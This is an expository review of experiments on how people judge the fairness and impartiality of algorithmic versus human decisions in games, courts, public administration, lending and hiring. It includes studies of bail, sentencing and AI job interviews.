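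Beforehand, each player said whether a human or an algorithm should decide. The human was anonymous and was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said how they would divide such tokens fairly. Neither decider had a stake in the outcome, so the experiment could test whether people chose the algorithm because they feared favouritism.

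At the start, everyone picked which of two paintings they preferred. Psychologists have long known that even such a trivial choice can make people favour those who chose the same. In one version of the experiment, nobody learned what the others had picked. In the second, the players and the human decider all knew, so the decider could favour players who had picked the same painting. If players chose the algorithm to avoid a biased human, more of them should have chosen it in the second version.

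Players chose the algorithm about as often when the paintings stayed secret (63.3% of the time) as when they didn't (63.9%). They also chose it about as often when the human might favour them (63.4%) as when the human might favour the other player (64.6%).

Players did notice the paintings, and knowing about them lowered ratings of the decisions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, for both fairness and satisfaction. Players apparently disliked the possibility of favouritism but did not choose the algorithm to avoid it. Expected bias did change choices a great deal in the experiment with biased admissions officers and lenders, but participants there knew that the human was biased, whereas a shared taste in paintings only made bias possible. The human deciders in Hamburg did not favour their own group. The Hamburg experiment is therefore good evidence that people can prefer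 an algorithm for reasons other than fear of bias, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they faced racial prejudice.

Those other reasons are less clear. The algorithm drew on several hundred people's ideas of fairness, and players may have trusted these more than one stranger's. Chugunova and Luhan point out that players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices, which counts against the idea that players were just avoiding an eccentric individual. Players who thought it was easy for humans to be unbiased chose the human slightly more often, though this evidence is weak. Players who had earned more than their partner from effort or talent were also more likely to choose the human.

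After seeing the results, players rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction. This comparison adjusts for how many tokens they had gained or lost. The difference in fairness is fragile, because it was only half as large, and could have been due to chance, in an analysis that included people who had no choice of decider. But players showed no sign of finding the algorithm's decisions fairer, although most had chosen it. They also didn't give higher ratings when they got the decider they had asked for.

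The algorithm had no favourites but was less consistent than the humans, though people usually assume that these two parts of impartiality go together. If 76% of the people surveyed had left a certain division of effort tokens alone, the algorithm left it alone with a probability of 76%. It made a separate draw for luck, effort and talent, so it could apply one idea of fairness to the coin toss and a conflicting one to the intelligence question. As a result, 13% of its decisions fitted no recognised principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the human decisions.

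Players rated decisions that followed no principle about 1.4 points lower for fairness, whether a human or a machine had made them. They minded the lack of a principle much more than they minded a machine making the decision. They were fairly tolerant of decisions that followed a principle they did not share.

### How a comparison with humans helps AI

A 2026 survey suggests that AI can seem less biased to people even when they have learned nothing new about it. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination if they applied for a public-sector job. They asked about selection by AI and by human recruiters, in random order. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people asked about human recruiters first worried less about AI than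 those asked about AI first, while people asked about AI first worried more about human recruiters than those asked about humans first.

The university reports the direction of these changes but not their size, so they may be small. People who worry less about discrimination by AI may still want a human recruiter, as most people did in the experiment with the HR manager.

The change is hard to justify as a judgment about AI. A reminder that humans discriminate is a good reason to think less of human recruiters, and it could reasonably affect whether someone would choose a recruiter or a program. But it isn't evidence that a particular program discriminates less than people had thought. It can even be evidence that the program discriminates more, because if recruiters have favoured men for years, a program trained on their choices will probably favour men too.

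Stoeckel warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making...* that people who want the public to accept AI may emphasise human failings without showing that a specific system works fairly. A supplier could do this without saying anything false, and it might work especially well where people already distrust the humans in charge, as many distrust politicians.

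### When ignoring context seems unfair

Some people object to what makes a machine look impartial. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them. Participants thought the algorithm reduced people to what it could measure and left out the context.

A company that has to dismiss some of its sales staff might use a program to rank them by last year's sales. If one employee sold little because she spent half the year training new colleagues, the program would rank her the same as anyone else with her figures. A manager who knew why her sales were low could make an exception for her, but could also make one for a friend. Taking away the manager's discretion prevents both exceptions.

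Procedural justice researchers list several features of a fair procedure, including consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information and a way to correct mistakes. The program does well on the first two. Its information about the employee is correct but leaves out what she would most want the company to know. People can therefore agree that a machine is more impartial and still disagree about whether it is fairer, so asking only one of these questions would misrepresent their views.

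Part of this objection may apply only to crude programs. A program could take account of the months spent on training, and a language model could read the employee's explanation. But each addition gives someone another chance to influence the result. Employees who write persuasively, for example, would have an advantage, and a company that wants its system to consider more context may have to accept that.

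### One rule with unequal errors

Even a machine that applies one rule to everyone, with no stake and no prejudice, can be much harder on one group than on another. Imagine that a loan program refuses everyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years. Two groups apply, and each consists of 1,000 people who would all repay. In group A, 5% have moved recently. In group B, where more people rent on short leases, 15% have. The numbers of good borrowers whom the program wrongly refuses are:

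group A: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

group B: 0.15 × 1,000 = 150

The program has no data on who belongs to which group, and it gives the same answer to any two people with the same details. But a reliable borrower from group B is three times as likely to be denied a loan as one from group A.

A distracted loan officer who wrongly refuses one good borrower in ten, more or less at random, also makes 200 mistakes, but 100 of them fall on each group. Two people with identical files may get different answers, so the officer is much less consistent than the program, but neither group does worse than the other.

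Testing the program for consistency would not reveal its problem, because the test only compares people with the same details. The bank would have to count the applicants it refused in each group who would have repaid, which is difficult because people who never received a loan have had no chance to show that they would repay it. A customer who sees the program apply the same rule to everyone has even less information than the bank.

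The bank could replace the rule for everyone, perhaps with a check on whether applicants have paid their rent. It could also require only one year at the same address from group B, but then it would no longer apply the same rule to everyone. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to such remedies. Their two experiments, with 1,193 participants, concerned algorithms that help employers decide whom to interview and courts decide whom to release on bail.

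People of all political leanings and backgrounds approved of an algorithm that was equally likely to recommend people from any group, and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically disadvantaged people over others with similar records. In the hiring experiment, liberals liked it as much as the one that treated groups equally, while conservatives disliked it as much as the one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, racial minorities and the dominant racial group split in the same way. So almost everyone may want an impartial machine but disagree about whether a special rule for group B would make the loan program more or less impartial.

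Lima and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people favoured bail algorithms with equal false positive rates, meaning that the algorithm wrongly labels harmless defendants as dangerous at the same rate in each group. A loan program would meet this standard if it refused the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, but the program here refuses 5% in one and 15% in the other. There are several such standards, and many are mathematically incompatible, so even a careful designer has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

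### Who expects machines to be impartial

Jago and Laurin found that people were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination. Such people have the most to gain from an impartial judge, so their interest doesn't necessarily mean they have the most faith in machines. Someone who thinks a program is only somewhat impartial may still choose it over a human they expect to be hostile. This could matter in court, because some racial groups trust the courts less than others do.

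Bonezzi and Ostinelli found the belief that machines are impartial among members of stigmatised groups as well as in the general population, so the people a biased algorithm would harm may not suspect it either. But *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2024), a study of 604 people, found that participants' racial identity affected how they judged biased decisions by algorithms.

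People's trust also depends on how the machine seems to work. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) combined existing data with four experiments on people from legally protected groups, such as racial minorities. They reacted more negatively to discrimination by an algorithm when it seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. Machines may therefore seem impartial partly because people assume they don't register race or gender. That assumption is mistaken if the machine uses postcodes, names or anything else that differs between groups.

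A human face can also change how impartial a machine seems. *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study in which 220 volunteers from Britain, Germany and the United States had job interviews with AI avatars. Most trusted the avatar, but those who didn't get the job trusted it less. To the researchers' surprise, people were more likely to feel unfairly treated when the avatar resembled them in gender or skin colour. Perhaps they had hoped for more sympathy from someone like themselves, as people often do in interviews, even though an impartial judge wouldn't offer it.

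## Courts: bail, sentencing and arbitration

People have good reasons to be wary of algorithmic judges, because a court can take away their liberty and they expect it to hear them first. The best-known evidence on how wary they are comes from two experiments in which Chen and colleagues gave people the same case with either a human or an algorithm as the judge to measure the human-AI fairness gap.

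### Three cases that John Smith loses

Each participant read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, he has bought a $2,500 camera online and wants a refund because he sees a smudge on the lens. An arbitrator has to decide whether the smudge exists and whether it discolours his photographs. In the second, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and a court has to decide whether he gets bail, mainly by considering whether he might flee or commit another offence. In the third, he has robbed a bank with a gun, and a teller in poor health has died of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and faces between 5 and 15 years in prison. John gets no refund in the first story, no bail in the second and the maximum sentence in the third.

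The stories presented both kinds of judge as very good at the job. In the bail story, for example, the human judge has a lot of experience, the algorithm uses machine learning, and each predicts John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy". The researchers also varied whether John got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. At a hearing before the algorithm, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm evaluates his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision follows a flowchart, so John can work out how much each factor mattered and what would have changed the result. The reasoning behind an uninterpretable decision is rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

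The first experiment, in September 2020, used a sample of 1,710 people that matched the US population on several characteristics. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the algorithm's average rating was 0.466 points lower than the human's.

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

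The gap was widest for sentencing, as Qin and colleagues' theory would suggest, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the gap is consistent across cases and that human judges have no special advantage in grave ones. With only about 550 people per case, the true gap could be 0.6 points wider for sentencing than for refunds without the experiment detecting it.

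The kind of case affected ratings more than the kind of judge did. People thought an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused to refund a camera. Perhaps they distrust private arbitration, as the researchers suggest. They may also have felt that John deserved to lose the robbery case more, since he admitted his part in the robbery but might have been right about the smudge.

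The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The algorithm scored 0.578 points lower than the human, a standardized difference of about d = −0.33. That lies between the overall average of −0.21 in Zehnle and colleagues' review and their −0.45 for law and public safety. The algorithm's average rating was about 4.2, slightly above the middle of the scale, and the human's was 4.8, so on average people saw the algorithm as less fair than the human but not as unfair.

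### What a hearing and a clear decision can offset

In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295. Both features raised ratings for the algorithm and the human judge, and the difference in the size of the increase between the two judges could be due to chance. The hearing result is surprising, because one might expect people to think it pointless to plead with a computer.

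Chen and colleagues therefore propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means making up for the algorithm's disadvantage by adding features of a fair procedure. If a court replaces a human judge with an algorithm and adds both features, the remaining gap is:

0.578 − 0.287 − 0.295 = −0.004

The gap disappears, but only if the human judge offered neither feature. The same sum gives a different result for other human procedures:

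| What the human judge already offers | Gap that remains if the algorithm offers both |
|---|---|
| Neither | about 0 |
| An interpretable decision only | 0.29 |
| A hearing only | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.58 |

These sums use the average effect of each feature across both kinds of judge. For the algorithm alone, the effects were slightly smaller, at 0.226 and 0.261. But the gap between the judges was also smaller than average when neither offered either feature, at roughly 0.48, so the two features still cancel it out. In a direct comparison, the researchers found no clear difference between an algorithm that offered both features and a human who offered neither. Each group had only about 600 people, so this comparison could have missed a gap of around 0.2.

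Offsetting would therefore help little in a court that already holds a full trial and publishes its reasoning. It is more promising for small claims that an official now decides from documents alone, in rulings that are hard to follow. If algorithmic hearings are cheap, people with such claims could get a hearing they wouldn't otherwise get.

Interpretable decisions also have a drawback, because people can exploit them. Chen and colleagues imagine an algorithm that gives heavier fines to drivers of flashy cars, because such drivers tend to go faster. A driver who knows this could paint a red car black and keep speeding. The problem arises when the algorithm relies on a stand-in for the conduct the law is meant to discourage. If the fine depends only on speed, a driver can lower it only by slowing down, which is the purpose of the law.

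A court could also raise its ratings dishonestly, by holding long hearings that never affect the result or by giving soothing but false explanations. The researchers acknowledge this danger. Participants knew only what the story told them about the procedure, so the experiments can't distinguish a procedure that has become fairer from one that only looks fairer.

### Accuracy mattered more than empathy

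To find out why people thought the algorithm was less fair, the researchers also asked them how often the judge would be right, whether it considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of these beliefs. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, people who thought the human and the algorithm were equally accurate would rate them as equally fair.

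Accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and thoroughness for 27.3%. Understanding John's perspective accounted for only 12.0%, and his opportunity to argue accounted for 2.0%. People's doubts about the algorithm were therefore more about its competence than its lack of empathy, even though they had read that it was highly accurate. Either they didn't quite believe this, or they found it easier to believe of an experienced judge.

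If this is right, the gap should shrink as people see evidence that AI is improving. Chen and colleagues think it could even reverse where decisions can be checked against a right answer, but their own figures suggest a more modest change. The gap in this analysis was 0.594 points, and 0.419 would remain if people thought both judges were equally accurate. It would shrink further if people also thought both were equally thorough, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

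The analysis also rests on the strong assumption that nothing else affected both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned the judge but not the beliefs. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but someone who simply dislikes machine judges might call one both inaccurate and unfair. In that case, proof of its accuracy would raise its fairness ratings less than the percentages suggest. Accuracy is also harder to prove for sentencing than for bail, because no later event can show that 15 years was the right punishment.

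### Reasons for one person's result

Someone who has lost may mainly want to know the reasons for the decision, which a flowchart of the procedure doesn't give. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested different kinds of reasons on 4,250 people in Germany, using scenarios about public authorities rather than courts. In these scenarios, an asylum seeker asks to move closer to his sister, a mother applies for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applies for a master's course. The decision letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

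Some letters gave no reasons, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some listed only its general criteria. The most detailed letters also explained the mother's own case. They said either that the daycare centres she had chosen were full (a causal explanation) or that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further from home (a counterfactual explanation). The table shows how much each kind of letter raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reasons.

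| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual explanation | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and a causal explanation | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Individual reasons raised the scores of automated decisions more than those of human ones, so the gap between them fell from more than 0.47 points with no reasons or only general ones to 0.21 with a counterfactual explanation and 0.17 with a causal one. For the university application, the gap almost disappeared. An automated decision with a causal explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reasons. An authority whose officials send refusals without reasons could therefore seem fairer if it automated its decisions and explained them, although it could gain more by having the officials explain their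 decisions.

The first row of the table is less encouraging, because a sentence about "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer even though it contains no information, since an authority should always follow them. When an official decided on the university application, this sentence worked as well as individual reasons did. People may therefore respond to the form of an explanation as well as its content. Henning and Langenbach also wrote the explanations themselves. A real machine-learning system finds correlations, and it may be impossible to say truthfully what caused its decision. Counterfactual explanations are easier to produce, because they only require finding a change to the inputs that would lead to a different result.

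Explanations may also make people less likely to appeal. According to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 out of 7 without an explanation, 4.46 when they read how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they read how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one.

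Courts may welcome fewer appeals, but whether this is good depends on which appeals people give up. An explanation that persuades someone with a hopeless case to accept the result saves everyone time, but if the decision was a mistake, the court loses its chance to correct it. The participants all imagined the same kind of unfavourable decision, so the reported results can't show whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones.

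The Dublin researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. This and the finding that accuracy matters more than empathy can both be true, because the two teams studied different questions. Chen and colleagues tried to explain why people rate algorithms below humans, and they didn't ask about respect. The Dublin team tried to explain why people prefer an AI-assisted decision with reasons to one without them. People may doubt an algorithm because they think it makes mistakes and also feel insulted when a court doesn't explain its decision.

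We know much less about people who have been through such a process. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in UK justice, found no studies of how people were affected when AI helped to handle or decide their cases. Compared with someone who has read about John Smith, a person who has spent a week in jail after an algorithm refused bail might care much more about who made the decision, or might care only about getting out.

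### Offenders who chose the computer

In one experiment, people did face a penalty, though only a financial one. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, used a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player earns more by holding back. Four players each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a common project. Each player's income was:

income = 200 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contributions

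For each point a player contributed, all four players received 0.5 each, so the contributor lost half a point but the group turned 1 point into 2. Everyone had to contribute all 200 points. Players who broke this rule chose whether a computer or a fifth participant would punish them. The fifth participant had watched the game and had no points to contribute.

In one version, both punishers had to apply the same fixed table, so someone who had contributed 100 points lost 95 whichever punisher they chose. Another version had two tables, under which that player would lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked a table at random, while the human was free to choose. In a third, the instructions didn't say how large the penalty would be.

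Players who had broken the rule by a large amount preferred the computer when they were uncertain how severe the penalty would be. The version with two tables shows why this could be sensible. If *p* is the chance that the human chooses the harsher table, the expected penalties are:

computer: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 150 = 122.5

human: 95 + 55*p*

The computer is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.5. Someone who has contributed almost nothing while others gave everything has good reason to expect a human to choose the harsher table. The computer is no more lenient on average, but anger at free riders doesn't affect its choice.

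After the punishment, players found the human and the computer about equally fair, except that they rated the milder penalty as fairer when the human chose it. They seem to have valued mercy, which a random draw can't show. The human punishers were usually reluctant to hand over the decision, but became more willing when they had to follow a fixed table that left them no discretion.

A small survey suggests that people may also see some advantage in automatic punishment for minor offences. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people whether a penalty would discourage others from offending. Participants thought two hours of community service for leaving dog waste on a public road would deter people more if an AI program had imposed it. There was no clear difference when the penalty was a year in prison for starting a fire that burned ten hectares of forest.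 This evidence is weak because the participants were mostly friends, relatives and fellow students of students on one course, and the groups differed in age and gender.

### Traffic accidents, divorces and killings

People's views also depend on what a dispute is about. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) gave 1,384 people in Japan one-sentence descriptions of 46 disputes and asked them to rate who should decide each, from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely a human). The average was lowest, at 2.46, for two drivers who had run a red light and crashed into each other. It was 2.54 for a purchase that never arrived, 3.03 for violence towards a child and 3.06 for a divorce.

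The middle of this scale is 2.5, so even for the traffic accident people were almost evenly divided, and for most disputes they leaned towards a human. They were more open to AI when a dispute was about formal rules than when it was about a relationship, which resembles the pattern Qin and colleagues found across many fields. In a second study with 596 people, participants' expectations of AI predicted their answers better than anything else measured.

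This research examined who should have the authority to decide. Two other Japanese experiments tested whose advice people follow when they decide themselves. In Japan, lay judges sit with professional ones and help to choose the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked people to imagine this role in a case where a judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

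The researchers expected people to side with the human judge when a defendant had a sympathetic story. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. The average answer was 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the wife who was fed up. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he was angry that she wanted him to move out. The average was 3.64 when the mother wanted to die and 5.98 when the son was angry. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no clear difference in either experiment.

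This could mean that people deferred to neither, although Watamura and colleagues take it to mean that they deferred equally to both. The experiments can't distinguish equal trust from indifference, because every participant saw two conflicting recommendations and there was no comparison group that saw none. The large effect of the defendant's story suggests that people mostly made up their own minds. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed a check on whether they had read the story carefully, leaving 787 of 1,735 people in the first experiment and 860 of 1,731 in the second.

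The result still counts against a strong general dislike of AI advice in criminal cases, though defendants might feel differently about an AI judge.

### Race and trust in judges who use AI

Some people have more reason than others to want an alternative to human judges. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of Black adults in the United States said that the courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than White people. The three researchers asked 1,800 Black, Hispanic and White participants to evaluate stories about bail and sentencing in which a judge relied on AI to varying degrees.

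Overall, participants saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. But Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. This fits the earlier finding that people are more interested in algorithms when they expect discrimination from humans. Distrust of courts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hispanic people in the United States also tend to trust the courts less than White people do, and the Hispanic participants didn't respond like the Black participants.

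The comparison between groups doesn't show that Black participants preferred AI to a human judge, because one group can rate AI-assisted judges higher than another group does but rate unassisted judges even higher. Greater trust also doesn't mean that the AI would treat them better. Fine and colleagues cite research in which risk-assessment algorithms disproportionately labelled Black defendants as high-risk, so the people most open to such a tool would also have the most to lose from it.

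### When a defendant should choose the machine

A defendant who could choose would have to compare the algorithm with the particular human judges available. Suppose an algorithm grants bail to 70% of people with a certain record. Human judges grant it to 75% on average, but half are lenient and grant it to 90%, while the rest are strict and grant it to 60%. A defendant who doesn't know which judge is sitting should choose the human, but one who knows the judge is strict should choose the algorithm. So should one who expects prejudice to reduce their chance of bail by 10 points, because their chance with an unknown human judge would then be 65%.

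What the defendant has to say also matters. John Smith was his family's only breadwinner, and a judge who heard this might be more willing to release him. If the algorithm considers only his record, he loses that chance by choosing the algorithm. A defendant with an ordinary story and an awkward manner loses less, and might even benefit if the algorithm ignores his manner.

An algorithm that takes arguments as input brings back some of the inequality between good and poor lawyers that a defendant might hope to escape. *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models argued both sides of real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, with another model acting as judge. The researchers varied which model argued each side and found that the quality of the arguments significantly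 influenced the AI judges. A defendant with a poor lawyer may therefore do better with a simple formula than with a language model, and has less reason to expect an AI judge to make up for the lawyer's weaknesses.

Accuracy appeals mainly to innocent defendants. Suppose an algorithm reaches the right verdict 95% of the time and a human judge 85% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. An innocent defendant should choose the algorithm, which lowers the chance of conviction from 15% to 5%, but a guilty one should choose the human, who raises the chance of acquittal from 5% to 15%. In the punishment game, the worst offenders preferred the computer because everyone already knew what they had done and only the penalty was uncertain.

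A guilty defendant might therefore want a human to decide the verdict and a machine to set the sentence, while an innocent one might want a machine to decide the verdict. If a court let people choose, human and algorithmic judges would get different groups of defendants. The algorithm might acquit more people because more innocent people had chosen it, so the court couldn't use acquittal rates to tell which judge was more lenient.

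## Hiring: choosing to be interviewed or assessed by AI

In 2025, a recruitment company in the Philippines let thousands of job applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, and most chose the AI. A year later, job seekers in the United States told researchers that they cared a great deal about having a human involved in hiring decisions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the AI in the Philippines only held the interviews, and human recruiters decided whom to hire.

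### Job interviews with Anna

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, the economist Brian Jabarian recalls that when the company considered using an AI interviewer, its first worry was that applicants wouldn't turn up. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with all 70,884 applications the company received for 48 job postings over three months. A computer randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications, about 60% to an AI interviewer, 20% to a human one and 20% to a choice between the two.

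The AI, a voice agent called Anna, interviewed applicants by phone. It disclosed at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Anna and the human recruiters used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to work changing shifts, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. Human recruiters reviewed all the interviews, including Anna's, together with the test scores and decided who would get a job offer.

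| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants were 12% more likely to get an offer after an AI interview, which only 15% of the company's recruiters had expected. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. Of the applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by AI were still in the job after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a person. In the revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

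One reason may be that the AI interviews covered more topics, 6.8 on average compared with 5.5 for the human ones. But recruiters also judged the AI interviews from a recording and a transcript, whereas they had held the human interviews themselves. Someone who has just spent fifteen minutes talking to an applicant may judge them differently from someone who only listens to the recording. A company might therefore get part of the same benefit by having one human hold the interview and another make the decision.

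Recruiters relied a little less on the AI's interviews than on their own. If an applicant's interview score was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an offer rose by 10 percentage points after a human interview but only by about 7 after an AI one. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to but rated both kinds of interview as about equally fair. In the company's survey, 5.98% of those with a human interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those with the AI. The size of this difference is uncertain, because only 84 people reported discrimination and 14% of those invited completed the survey. The difference also doesn't show that hiring became less discriminatory, since a human made the hiring decision in both groups. The human interviewers may have said things that offended applicants,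 or applicants may have assumed that a machine has no prejudices.

About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. The company had no role in the analysis, although Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study.

### Why 78% chose the AI

Among applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% for those who applied remotely and 69% for those who walked into a recruitment centre.

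Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a main reason. Remote applicants could talk to Anna at any time, even right after receiving the invitation, but had to wait for a human recruiter. This advantage probably mattered less to people already at a recruitment centre.

The way the company offered the choice may also have led more applicants to choose the AI. If remote applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Staying on the line was then the easiest option, and some people may have kept to the option they started with, as in the loan survey. At the recruitment centres, a human recruiter asked the question, and some people may have found it awkward to say they would rather talk to a machine. The 69% is therefore probably a better guide than the 82% to what applicants thought of AI interviewers.

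Enthusiasm for AI explains only a small part of the result. Among surveyed applicants, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work chose the AI interviewer, as did 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively.

Given a choice, 22% of applicants chose a human interviewer, but when applicants had no choice, only 5% of AI interviews ended in a refusal. Apparently, most people who prefer a human will accept an AI if they want the job. A company that offered no choice would therefore see few refusals and might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone minded.

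Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose the human. Because people took the tests after the interview, the interviewer could have affected how hard they tried or whether they took the tests at all. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared people who chose an interviewer with people who were assigned the same one. The pattern was similar but weaker, and after they adjusted for other characteristics, three of the four differences could have been due to chance.

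### When the choice itself counts against an applicant

If weaker applicants are more likely to choose the AI, an employer can learn something from the choice before anyone has asked a question. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI. The share of strong applicants in each group is then:

chose the AI: (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.86) = 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 45%

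chose the human: (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 68%

Choosing the human raises the estimate by 18 percentage points, while choosing the AI lowers it by only 5, because a choice that most people make is weak evidence about any one of them. The actual differences in test scores were modest, so the choice may be weaker evidence in practice than in this example.

Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the Philippine experiment to build a model of how employers and applicants would respond to this information. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, applicants in the model choose the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. Who gains depends on whether the employer takes that choice into account and whether applicants realise it does.

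If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses. It is as if a school let every student take the easier of two exams but kept the same pass mark. The employer hires more strong applicants but also more weak ones.

If applicants don't know that the employer considers their choice of interviewer, the employer can use that choice to correct its assessments and hire more accurately. This helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. An applicant who chose Anna, the AI interviewer, because it was convenient to talk at ten in the evening would not know that her choice had counted against her.

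Even when everyone in the model knows that the choice matters, employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weak applicants still do worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. Weak applicants could look strong by choosing the human interviewer, but they would have to give up the AI interview, in which they expected to do better.

Giving applicants the right to choose their interviewer can harm the ones who most need protection, because employers may judge their ability by that choice. Convenience could make this worse. If many people choose the AI just to avoid waiting, the choice is a weaker sign of their ability, but an employer who doesn't know their reasons may still read too much into it.

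These results come from a model, and nobody has observed a company moving from one of these situations to another. In the experiment, recruiters who dealt with remote applicants couldn't see whether someone had chosen the AI or been assigned to it, although those at the recruitment centres could. Companies could likewise hide the choice from whoever makes the decision. Chicago Booth also mentions assigning interviewers at random and limiting how employers use personal data. In the researchers' simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best results overall.

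### A human decision or fewer wrong rejections

The Philippine applicants could choose who interviewed them but not who made the decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States about the decision. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers estimate how much each feature affects their choices.

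Each job seeker saw eight pairs of hiring systems and, from each pair, picked the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. In one pair, for example, the AI in the first system decided alone, wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants, and gave no explanation. In the second system, the AI made a suggestion and a human decided. That system wrongly rejected about 30% of qualified applicants but gave a meaningful explanation.

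Someone who picks the second system might care about the human or about the explanation, and a single answer can't show which. But the researchers chose each feature at random. Across the roughly 30,000 systems that people saw, those with a human and those without one therefore had about the same error rates and explanations on average. Any difference in how often people picked them must come from the human:

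effect of a feature = share of systems picked with the feature − share picked without it

The estimates imply that people picked a system about 59% of the time when a human made the decision and about 32% when the AI decided alone, a difference of 27 percentage points. The other effects can be interpreted the same way.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on how often people picked it, in percentage points |
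|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with help from AI, not AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
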